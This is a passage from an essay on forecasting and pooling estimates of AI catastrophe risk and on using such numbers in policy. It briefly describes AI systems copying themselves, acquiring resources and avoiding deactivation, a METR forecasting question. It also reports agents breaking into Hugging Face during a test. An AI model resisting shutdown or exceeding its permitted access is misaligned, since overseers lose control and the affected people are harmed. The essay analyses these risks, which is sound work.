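Another explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. To test this, the participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change the participants' estimates. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a test. For a typical pair of opponents,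 learning the answer would be expected to shrink a 22.7-percentage-point gap to about 21.5.

The sceptics' own figures explain why the effect is so small. The median sceptic gave METR's finding a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If it does not happen, consistency requires them to go down to

(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) / 0.99 ≈ 0.09%

which is hardly a change. A positive finding would matter a great deal to them, but they did not expect one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which resembles this crux more than anything the participants had seen by 2023, but a break-in during a test does not establish all three abilities.

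For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster's estimate of AI-caused extinction reached 5%, and the concerned group would learn most if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates. Relying on respected colleagues in this way may be sensible, because they usually change their minds for a reason. But if everybody waits for their colleagues to change their estimates first, a group can keep an estimate long after the evidence has changed.

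The remaining questions differed between the groups. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution in principle, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in practice.

The third explanation was that the groups differed about the longer term, and here the answers were more revealing.

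| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a halved population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

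The two groups almost agreed that AI will do most thinking better than people by 2100. They also gave similar chances of a very bad result over a thousand years. The concerned group placed most of that danger before 2100, whereas the sceptics spread it over the centuries. The sceptics thought AI would need physical as well as mental abilities, that some tasks would still require people, and that killing everybody would remain difficult even for an advanced system. They also expected AI systems to develop dangerous goals less often, and society to respond better, than the concerned group did. A forecast for the next thousand years deserves very little weight as a prediction, but these answers show that the sceptics did not dismiss the danger altogether.

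Rosenberg and colleagues also considered whether the groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Concerned participants were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help to forecast anything. This looks like the choice of reference class again, combined with a disagreement about how much a chain of reasoning can prove. A single news event by 2030 would not settle either disagreement.

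### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. They made estimates for both slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

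| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as roughly a fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

A Bloomberg article from September 2026, which Insider.gr carried in Greek, also gives the panel's estimates without either assumption. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. The experts' figure for 2100 is less than half what it was in the 2022 tournament, while the superforecasters' figure has barely changed. The panel and the tournament had different members, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. Recruiting fewer people from the effective altruism movement could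 produce the same result.

Superforecasters are sometimes more worried about AI than experts are. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Experts gave a 62% chance, and the public gave 35%.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critique of an earlier round, objects that the slow scenario already described something close to AGI. If so, respondents who expected less progress than that had no scenario to match their view, and the estimates for slow progress may be too high for such a world. The critique also points out that respondents predicted what percentage of panellists would pick each scenario in 2030 as the best match, and that the institute reported this percentage as the scenario's probability. Someone who is sure that the panel will split 30 to 70 over an ambiguous situation would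 answer 30% for rapid progress without believing it has a 30% chance of happening.

The scenarios do allow one check on the experts, who have said in advance how much each one would change their estimates. By the end of 2030, people should have a fair idea which scenario was closer to what happened. Anyone can then check whether the experts revise their estimates as they said they would, even though nobody will know whether 2% or 10% was right.

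### Combining conflicting numbers

Suppose five people put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, and a reader wants a single figure. The table shows several ways to pool these estimates and how the result changes when one person's estimate becomes more extreme.

| Pooling rule | Original five | If 0.1% becomes one in a million | If 50% becomes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 15.2% | 15.2% | 24.2% |
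| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.0% | 7.1% |

The ordinary mean suits a reader who thinks that one of the five people is right but has no idea which. The estimates of 20% and 50% make up more than nine tenths of the total, so one alarmist, or one person who misread the question, can raise the mean a lot. Changing the lowest estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million would hardly affect it.

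To use the median, we need to assume only that the middle of the group is sensible. It is the safest choice when some people may exaggerate, which is one reason the institute uses it. But it ignores how extreme the other estimates are. If the people at 20% and 50% had seen secret test results and moved to 99%, the median would stay at 5%.

The geometric mean of odds treats a move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as roughly equal to a move from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, which makes sense if evidence multiplies people's odds. Suppose all five people learn something that is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The geometric mean gives 14.4% whether they update before or after pooling. The ordinary mean gives 30% if they update first and 42% if they pool first. Giving more weight to the people who found the news less surprising would make the ordinary mean consistent, but hardly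 anyone who averages survey answers does this.

The rule's drawback is that it is sensitive to tiny probabilities, which people judge badly. A single answer of exactly zero would bring the whole group's estimate to zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, which compares these rules on data from the tournament, leaves out the zeros, most of which came from superforecasters. Dropping them makes the calculation possible, but it also removes the most sceptical people from the pool.

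The choice of pooling rule matters most when a group is divided. The sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. With equal weights, the ordinary mean of the two is 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. These results differ by a factor of about six, so "the average forecast" is ambiguous unless the rule is named.

A single pooled figure also hides how unsure each person was. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts, on questions such as how soon AI would reach various milestones, came from disagreement between the experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. The spread of the experts' best guesses therefore leaves out about half of the uncertainty.

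### When several people agree

Averages also ignore whether people have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then sees a result that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and moves to odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. Every rule in the table gives 25% for the pair, which is correct if they saw the same experiment. If they saw separate experiments with independent results, somebody who knew about both should multiply the starting odds by three twice, which gives even odds, or 50%. Nobody can tell from the two probabilities alone whether the combined figure should be 25% or 50%.

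For p(doom) the usual problem is too much overlap. Statisticians have a formula for how much a crowd is worth when its members tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, the average of n people is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. With r = 0.5, a hundred people are worth about two. Adding a million more would not get them past two. Kauk's 241 language models, which learned from much the same texts, are an extreme case.

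A good way to judge a consensus is to ask whether it would exist even if the claim were false. Suppose a hundred people put the probability of catastrophe at 10% because they all read the same persuasive essay. They would have been persuaded whether or not it contained a mistake, so their agreement is no evidence that the essay is right, and a reader would do better to study the essay. The same applies to a hundred people who say 0.1% because they all learned to start with a base rate and chose the same one. Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it from different fields and with different methods, or when some of them had a reason to want another answer.

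On the tournament questions that have since been resolved, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, because many individual errors cancelled out. But nearly everyone underestimated AI progress, and pooling cannot remove an error that the whole group makes in the same direction.

### How many answers a check would need

As with Hubinger's figure, survival would be weak evidence about whose forecast of extinction was better. If people are still here in 2100, their survival will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. An observer who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would then put the probability at 50.7% for the superforecasters' and 49.3% for the experts'.

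It takes a lot of data to distinguish small probabilities even when there are plenty of similar events. Suppose one forecaster says that each event in a long list has a 1% chance and another says 3%. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the 3% forecaster by three. Each event that does not happen multiplies the odds in favour of the 1% forecaster by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. If 1% is correct, the average gain per question, measured in natural logarithms so that multiplication becomes addition, is

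0.99 × ln(0.99/0.97) − 0.01 × ln 3 ≈ 0.0092

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 325 questions. If 3% is correct, the average gain is 0.0132 and it takes about 230 questions. These are typical figures, and an unlucky run could need many more.

Large disagreements are far easier to settle. With forecasts of 0.12% and 20% for each event, about four questions would typically be enough if 20% were correct, and about fourteen if 0.12% were. The main obstacle to judging between sceptics and concerned people is that there are not even four independent questions of the right kind. Questions about AI accidents next year would not be independent, because the accidents would depend on the same few companies. They might also fail to distinguish the two groups, because a person who thinks AI will be dangerous only after it surpasses humans may expect as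 few accidents next year as anyone else.

### Results from short-range questions

The tournament included many questions with early deadlines, partly so that researchers could see whether accuracy went with any particular view of the distant future. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

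| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though not well. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the participants' forecasts of how much computation a dollar would buy also soon proved wrong. The estimated actual value fell outside the range they had been 90% sure of.

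Four results in AI, three of them tests of language models, are too few to show that the experts understand AI better and that their 3% for extinction deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Specialists may generally expect a lot of their own field, which happened to be right for AI between 2022 and 2025. Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where it made them less accurate. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Experts also missed by more on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

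Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but neither group beat either of two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than typical individuals' forecasts and perhaps slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

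The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about AI than inaccurate ones. Neither sceptics nor people concerned about AI can therefore use the popular argument that good forecasters agree with them. But the result does not show that skill is irrelevant to long-range questions. The accuracy scores cover subjects from bioweapons to solar power, and a sample of 38 questions, many about unlikely events that did not happen, may be too small to separate skill from luck.

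### Longer horizons

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were open for an average of 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers a period about 130 times as long. Evidence on how accurate forecasts are over periods between these two lengths is scarce, because researchers have to record forecasts and then wait decades to check them.

In a study published in 2023, Philip Tetlock and others scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about slowly changing features of world politics. Some of the forecasts covered 25 years. Experts on the spread of nuclear weapons predicted it better than people without that expertise, but experts on national borders had no such advantage. Rosenberg and colleagues summarise the study as showing that experts can beat a simple base rate over 25 years on some kinds of question, although they are much less accurate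 than over two years or less.

This is mildly encouraging for long-range forecasting, and slightly more so for experts than for generalists. But the questions covered subjects that change slowly and have many comparable cases in history. By 1988 several countries had built nuclear weapons, and many others had considered it and stopped. An expert could learn from both groups, but an expert on AI has no past cases of superintelligence to study.

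### Scoring people on what others will say

Researchers who cannot wait until 2100 to score a forecast can ask a question that will be answered sooner. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and two colleagues, 2022) proposed supplementing ordinary scores with tests of how well people predict other forecasters' judgements. In one such test, reciprocal scoring, each participant gives their own forecast and also predicts what superforecasters and experts will say on average. The organisers can score that prediction as soon as those groups have given their forecasts. The tournament used reciprocal scoring for all its questions about years after 2030.

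The participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of AI-caused extinction by 2100. Among superforecasters, the median was 0.088% for the top fifth and 0.38% for the whole group. Among AI experts, it was 0.24% for the top fifth and 3% for the whole group, but that top fifth had only five people.

Hadshar reports some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores are more accurate on short-range questions, though nobody knows whether this extends to long-range ones. The two may be connected because a person who can predict the forecasts of others probably understands the arguments on both sides. But superforecasters got their higher scores by better predicting other superforecasters, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so familiarity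 could explain the result without any special insight into AI.

A more basic limitation is that the method rewards knowing the consensus even when the consensus is wrong. If the organisers had scored the olympiad question this way, the best score would have gone to somebody who correctly predicted that the others would expect a gold medal many years too late. Reciprocal scores can help identify people who have not listened to the other side, but they are poor evidence against somebody who can predict what everyone will say and still thinks the others are mistaken.

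### What a good record transfers

A forecaster with a strong short-range record probably is well calibrated, looks up base rates, notices when a story is vivid rather than likely, and changes their estimate when the facts change. These habits should help with any question, including one about extinction. They also give some protection against the errors that come from multiplying probabilities, although the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises still gave an overall probability that did not match their probabilities for the individual premises.

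Track records are much weaker evidence about very small probabilities. Hardly anyone has answered enough questions to show that their 0.1% differs from their 1%, which is a tenfold difference in a p(doom). Short-range tournaments may even encourage forecasters to nearly always expect things to stay as they are. Most dramatic events do not happen in a given year, so these forecasters will do well, as the rule that predicts no change did. They would keep doing well until the year of a catastrophe, so their record before then would not show whether one was coming.

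Knowing a lot about AI progress helps mainly with the first link of Grace's chain, that very capable AI will exist, and the sceptics and the concerned group already agreed about that link for 2100. A forecaster who had correctly forecast every benchmark result since 2022 would have earned more trust about when such AI will arrive, but not necessarily about whether its goals will be bad or whether people will stop it in time. The two groups differ most on those later links, which short-range questions have so far tested least.

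More results will arrive in 2030. One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so if he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one on the arrival of AGI. Evidence about what happens after that will have to come from questions such as METR's about whether AI systems can keep themselves running against people's wishes, and from how companies and governments respond if they can.

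## Acting on a single probability

People have to make decisions about AI before those results arrive. If a decision depends only on whether the probability of catastrophe is above a certain threshold, they can calculate that threshold.

### The break-even probability

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A 10% chance of winning £100 has an expected value of £10. Similarly, if a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, the expected loss is pL. A precaution that removes a share r of the risk avoids an expected loss of prL. It is worth its cost C if p is above the break-even probability

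p* = C/(rL)

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and removes a fifth of the risk. If the catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, p* is 1/(0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%. If it would cost 10,000 units, p* is 0.05%. Suppose also that one adviser puts p at 0.4% and another puts it at 5%.

| | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Net gain from the precaution if p is 0.4% | −0.2 | 7 |
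| Net gain from the precaution if p is 5% | 9 | 99 |

The advisers disagree about the precaution when the loss is smaller, so the decision depends on who is right, but both recommend it when the loss is larger. The 2022 tournament's median probabilities of AI-caused extinction by 2100, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, also fall on either side of 0.5%, but both are well above 0.05%.

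Even when the advisers' disagreement affects the decision, one mistake can be much worse than the other. With the smaller loss, taking the precaution wastes 0.2 units if the first adviser is right, while refusing it gives up 9 units if the second is right. An official who gives the second adviser only a 3% chance of being right has an overall probability of catastrophe of about 0.54%, which is just enough to justify the precaution.

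The share of the risk that the precaution removes, r, matters as much as p, and a p(doom) doesn't measure it. If the precaution removes 2% of the risk instead of 20%, both thresholds rise tenfold, to 5% and 0.5%.

Economists often estimate L from the value that governments place on preventing a death. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American agencies use about $10 million per life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Suppose a precaution costs 1% of one year's GDP, or $850 per person, and removes a tenth of the risk. Its break-even probability is 850/(0.1 × 10,000,000), or 0.085%, even if future generations are given no weight.

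### How much to spend on safety

Jones took the idea for his model from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount. In the model, people choose how much to spend on reducing a one-off risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. His main case sets the risk at 1% and counts only people alive today. Unlimited spending could remove half of the risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones finds that people in this case should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

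These figures seem inconsistent. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft appears to compare the benefit with one year's payments, although people would pay for ten years. If the cost includes all ten years, the main case gives no spending for a 1% risk. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4% and reaches 15.8% of GDP at a risk of 10%.

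Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the risk ranged from 0 to 2% and most of the other inputs varied too. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the simulations. The same problem affects these results, so they do not show that heavy spending is worthwhile at such low risks. Valuing future people could still justify it. In one variant, Jones counts one future generation as large as today's population, which triples the value at stake and would lower the 2.4% threshold to 0.8%.

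The 2.4% threshold is almost thirty times the 0.085% in the earlier example, mainly because the spending is assumed to remove less of the risk. The example assumed that 1% of a year's GDP removes a tenth of the risk, while in Jones's main case it removes about a third of one per cent of the risk. Both figures are assumptions, and better evidence about r could change the decision more than a long argument about whether p is 1% or 5%.

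### Growth against the risk of extinction

Whether to develop the technology at all is a separate question. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) weighs much faster economic growth against the chance that AI kills everyone. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes a simple version in which AI has a 1% chance of ending the world each year. People in this model would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a fifty-fold increase in consumption. Over forty years, 10% annual growth would multiply income by 45 and a 1% annual risk would accumulate to 33%, which roughly matches those numbers.

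The result depends on a utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing. SIEPR's version uses logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. This corresponds to a coefficient of relative risk aversion, θ, of 1. If θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing has a ceiling. In slides on the same work, Jones (2025) reports that the acceptable risk drops from 33% when θ is 1 to 2% or less when θ is 2 or 3, because people who are already rich gain little from consuming more and lose a lot by dying. Jones finds that this caution extends even to a technological singularity, in which growth becomes explosive.

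Medical progress from AI would raise the risk that people would accept. Even with θ = 3, Jones finds that people would accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI halved death rates, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. If someone has 40 years left and would have 80 if AI went well, a 50% risk of extinction leaves their expected years of life unchanged. The acceptable risk would be lower if they valued later years less. This reasoning treats extinction as the sum of many individual deaths. Growiec and Prettner point out that people may accept more risk to their own lives than to humanity as a whole, because when one person dies, others survive and have children.

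Growiec and Prettner use their tree of outcomes to ask how much risk a benevolent planner would tolerate. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and the planner discounts future wellbeing by 3% a year. The first column of results below gives the highest acceptable chance that AI kills everyone as soon as it takes over. (One passage in the paper puts the figure for θ = 1.5 at 0.0028%, but the paper's table and discussion give 0.28%.)

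| Risk aversion (θ) | Growiec and Prettner's result | Same formula, with a year of life worth 4.5 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 10% |

The last column recalculates the published results using Jones's value of life. The formula measures consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, where life is no better than death, and the published results correspond to a present level of about 47,000 times that minimum. With θ = 1.5, this makes one year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones's value implies about 4.5, since he values 40 remaining years at 180 years of consumption. Using his value raises the acceptable risk from 0.28%, which is below most experts' estimates, to 20%, which is above many of them. Both columns suggest that more risk-averse people should accept less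 risk. But the claim that a planner with realistic preferences would refuse almost any risk depends on where the formula sets subsistence.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much the planner would pay to eliminate the risk. With θ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If the chance of immediate extinction is 1%, with a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, the planner would still give up a quarter of consumption. These amounts stay large under Jones's value of life, so the conclusion that safety is worth a great deal holds even if p changes a lot. But they are payments for complete safety, which no one can currently provide. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety research. That seems plausible, since the estimate they cite for 2020 is only about $50 million,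 but it also requires that more spending would lower the risk.

### Pascal's mugging

With θ = 0.7, the planner accepts a 99% chance of extinction because the wellbeing in the remaining 1% is infinite. Most people would take this as a sign that the calculation has gone wrong. Yudkowsky's thought experiment "Pascal's mugging" shows the same problem on a smaller scale. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous benefit in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small the probability you give his promise, he can name a benefit large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

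Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), see a similar danger in arguments about AI. Some people count everyone who might ever live among the losses from extinction, which makes the total loss almost unlimited. Preventing extinction then becomes everybody's top priority whatever the probability, as long as it is above zero.

A probability between 1% and 10% is not tiny in this sense. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that, and few would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing. A simple test is whether a precaution is still worthwhile when we count only the people alive today. The precaution that cost $850 per person is easily worthwhile on that test at a 1% risk, so the case for it does not depend on vast numbers of future people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk to billions of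 lives would justify drastic measures, but their main objection is that nobody has good grounds for the 1% estimate.

Pascal's mugging can still arise if r, the share of the risk that an action removes, is tiny. If the risk is 10% and one person's donation removes a billionth of it, the chance that the donation prevents a catastrophe is 1 in 10 billion. The donation may still be worthwhile, as voting in a large election can be, but the donor can't justify it by saying that 10% is a large number.

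### Shrinking a noisy estimate

Even someone who accepts expected-value reasoning should hesitate to put a forecaster's number straight into the formula. Suppose a reader's own best guess is 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, and a forecaster says 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the reader considers both figures equally unreliable, a reasonable compromise is the geometric mean of the odds, which is about 1 to 95, or 1%. If the forecaster's typical error is three times as large as the reader's, the forecaster's figure should get only a tenth of the weight, and the result is 0.16%. Statisticians call this shrinking an estimate towards a prior, which here is the reader's initial guess.

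Shrinking a forecast toward a prior can also raise it. A reader who starts at 5% and hears 0.01% from an equally unreliable forecaster should move to about 0.23%. The method requires choosing a prior, which brings back the problems with reference classes. The forecaster may also have already shrunk the figure, and shrinking it again would overcorrect.

When the errors are large, the middle of the reader's range is also a poor guide to expected loss, which depends on the mean. In the first example, the middle is 1%, but the mean is about 3% if the typical error in both starting figures is a factor of ten. A reader who compares the 1% with a break-even probability of 2% will wrongly reject the precaution.

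### Precautions that backfire, and forecasts that include them

A precaution can increase the danger. If one country restricts its developers, for example, less careful developers elsewhere may take the lead. Suppose a measure has a 70% chance of removing 20% of the risk and a 30% chance of adding 30% to it. On average it removes

0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 5%

of the risk, so its break-even probability is four times what it would be if it always removed 20%. If its chance of success is only 60%, the average is zero and the measure is not worth taking however high p is. Someone who believes that catastrophe is 90% likely still has to show that a particular treaty or ban would help.

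A probability can also mislead officials when forecasters have already factored in the precautions they expect people to take. Suppose the risk is 10% without a certain safety rule, the rule would remove 80% of it, and forecasters think the government is 90% likely to adopt the rule. They will report a risk of 10% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 2.8%. If the rule's break-even probability is 5%, an official who relies on their figure will reject the rule and leave everyone facing the full 10%. Some of the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates because governments had begun to take AI seriously, so those lower estimates are not a reason for governments to stop.

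A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared this with asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of one killing us would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be foolish. Scientists can calculate the asteroid risk as if nobody did anything. The reader saw no such baseline for AI, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. An official should therefore ask forecasters for two probabilities, one assuming that the government adopts a particular measure and one assuming that it doesn't. The difference between them is the rp in the break-even calculation.

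### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI catastrophe.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past cases. This works well for coin tosses and fairly well for car accidents, where using a different set of past drivers might change an insurer's estimate by 20%, but it is harder for political events. "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" argues that extinction caused by AI is so unlike anything before it that past extinctions and industrial revolutions give no information about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

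A forecaster can also derive the probability from a trusted theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. They can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent theory for technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated how much computation AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but these estimates do not address whether people would keep control of it.

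That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think only spares forecasters from explaining themselves. A good track record does not solve this problem, because it cannot show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of ordinary questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better, partly because few ordinary questions are about rare events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1% chance, around 1,200 forecasts, still far more than anyone has, would usually be enough to give odds of 20 to 1 that the first is better.

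Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that selection effects and social pressure push the estimates up. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because, they argue, the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people. That may be fair when deciding who should justify a law, but it does not help anyone find the best estimate.

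Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument, which they repeated in 2026, is political and concerns public explanation. They say that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on the open release of AI models, for example, would burden particular people and companies. Officials may not even agree on what a p(doom) means. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% and considered that optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would call a figure optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower.

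They recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also see a use for forecasts of nearer, more measurable things, such as AI's effect on jobs.

### Replies

Defenders of forecasting answer that officials who ignore stated probabilities still estimate risks. Calling a risk "negligible" or "not urgent" is an estimate, in words that listeners will understand differently. Numbers at least make the disagreement visible. They also make people more accountable, because a probability stated for a nearer event, such as a major cyberattack by AI, can later prove badly wrong. This is a good reason for forecasters to publish numbers, but it does not show that a government may ban something because of them, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

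Unreliable forecasts also undermine confidence that things will be fine. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and a reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. A person can sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. For example, we know that petrol will make a fire worse even if we don't know how strong the fire is. But the effects of restricting AI are much less obvious, and Narayanan and Kapoor left their argument for a later essay. The same reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they should also help if it is high.

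In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of arguing that because nobody can predict what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy". Cowen had written that nobody could foresee the effects of fire or the printing press, that extinction was one distant possibility among many, and that we should go ahead with AI. Alexander asks what we would think if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but few people would relax. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance would not make anyone safer.

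Alexander claims that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability, although ignorance does not imply any particular number. His own figure of 33% for extinction caused by AI needs better support than this rule. But he is right that ignorance does not make a danger small. His criticism applies to anyone who cites Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as evidence that the risk is low, but it does not fully apply to Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, who say that the risk is unknown and that governments should still prepare.

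### Who is deciding

A person choosing a career can act on a hunch. Someone who leaves medicine to work on AI safety because they feel the risk is about 10% is mostly using their own time, and doesn't have to prove the estimate to the public. The exact number may not matter much to them either. Lowering it from 10% to 5% halves the value of the safety work, but they may be five times better at one job than at the other, which would affect the choice more.

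A charitable funder spends donors' money, so it should be able to give them its reasons. It needs p, the probability of catastrophe, to compare AI safety with a different cause, such as preventing malaria, but not to compare AI safety projects with each other. Suppose one project costs $10 million and removes 0.01% of the risk, and another costs $40 million and removes 0.02%. The first removes twice as much risk per dollar, whatever p is.

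A company that develops AI gets much of the profit, while people who never agreed to the risk bear most of the loss. Suppose a delay would cost a company worth $1 trillion about $1 billion and remove a fifth of the risk. If the company counts only its own value as the loss, the delay is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.5%. If it counts the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each, the threshold falls to about 0.00015%, more than three thousand times lower. A company can therefore estimate the probability accurately and still take far too much risk. Jones says that the outcome is almost certainly inefficient without intervention, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Growiec and Prettner add that the few people who run these companies may be unusually willing to gamble. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that private forecasts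 may help companies decide, but a chief executive's private estimate does not justify exposing everyone else to the danger.

Because governments can force people to obey, they owe them the fullest explanation, whether they restrict AI development or allow it. Developers can reasonably reject the belief that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but the people living with the risk can just as reasonably reject the belief that the chance is negligible. A government that allows a dangerous development has also decided who will bear the risk. The more a measure takes away from developers and the harder it is to reverse, the better the government's evidence must be. Requiring developers to report serious incidents therefore needs much less evidence than forbidding them to train large models.

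## Acting on a range of probabilities

A break-even calculation needs one probability of catastrophe, or an average of several. If three advisers put the chance at 0.1%, 5% and 20%, and nobody can defend a way of weighting them, an official can instead keep all three figures and look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever is right.

### Beliefs without a single number

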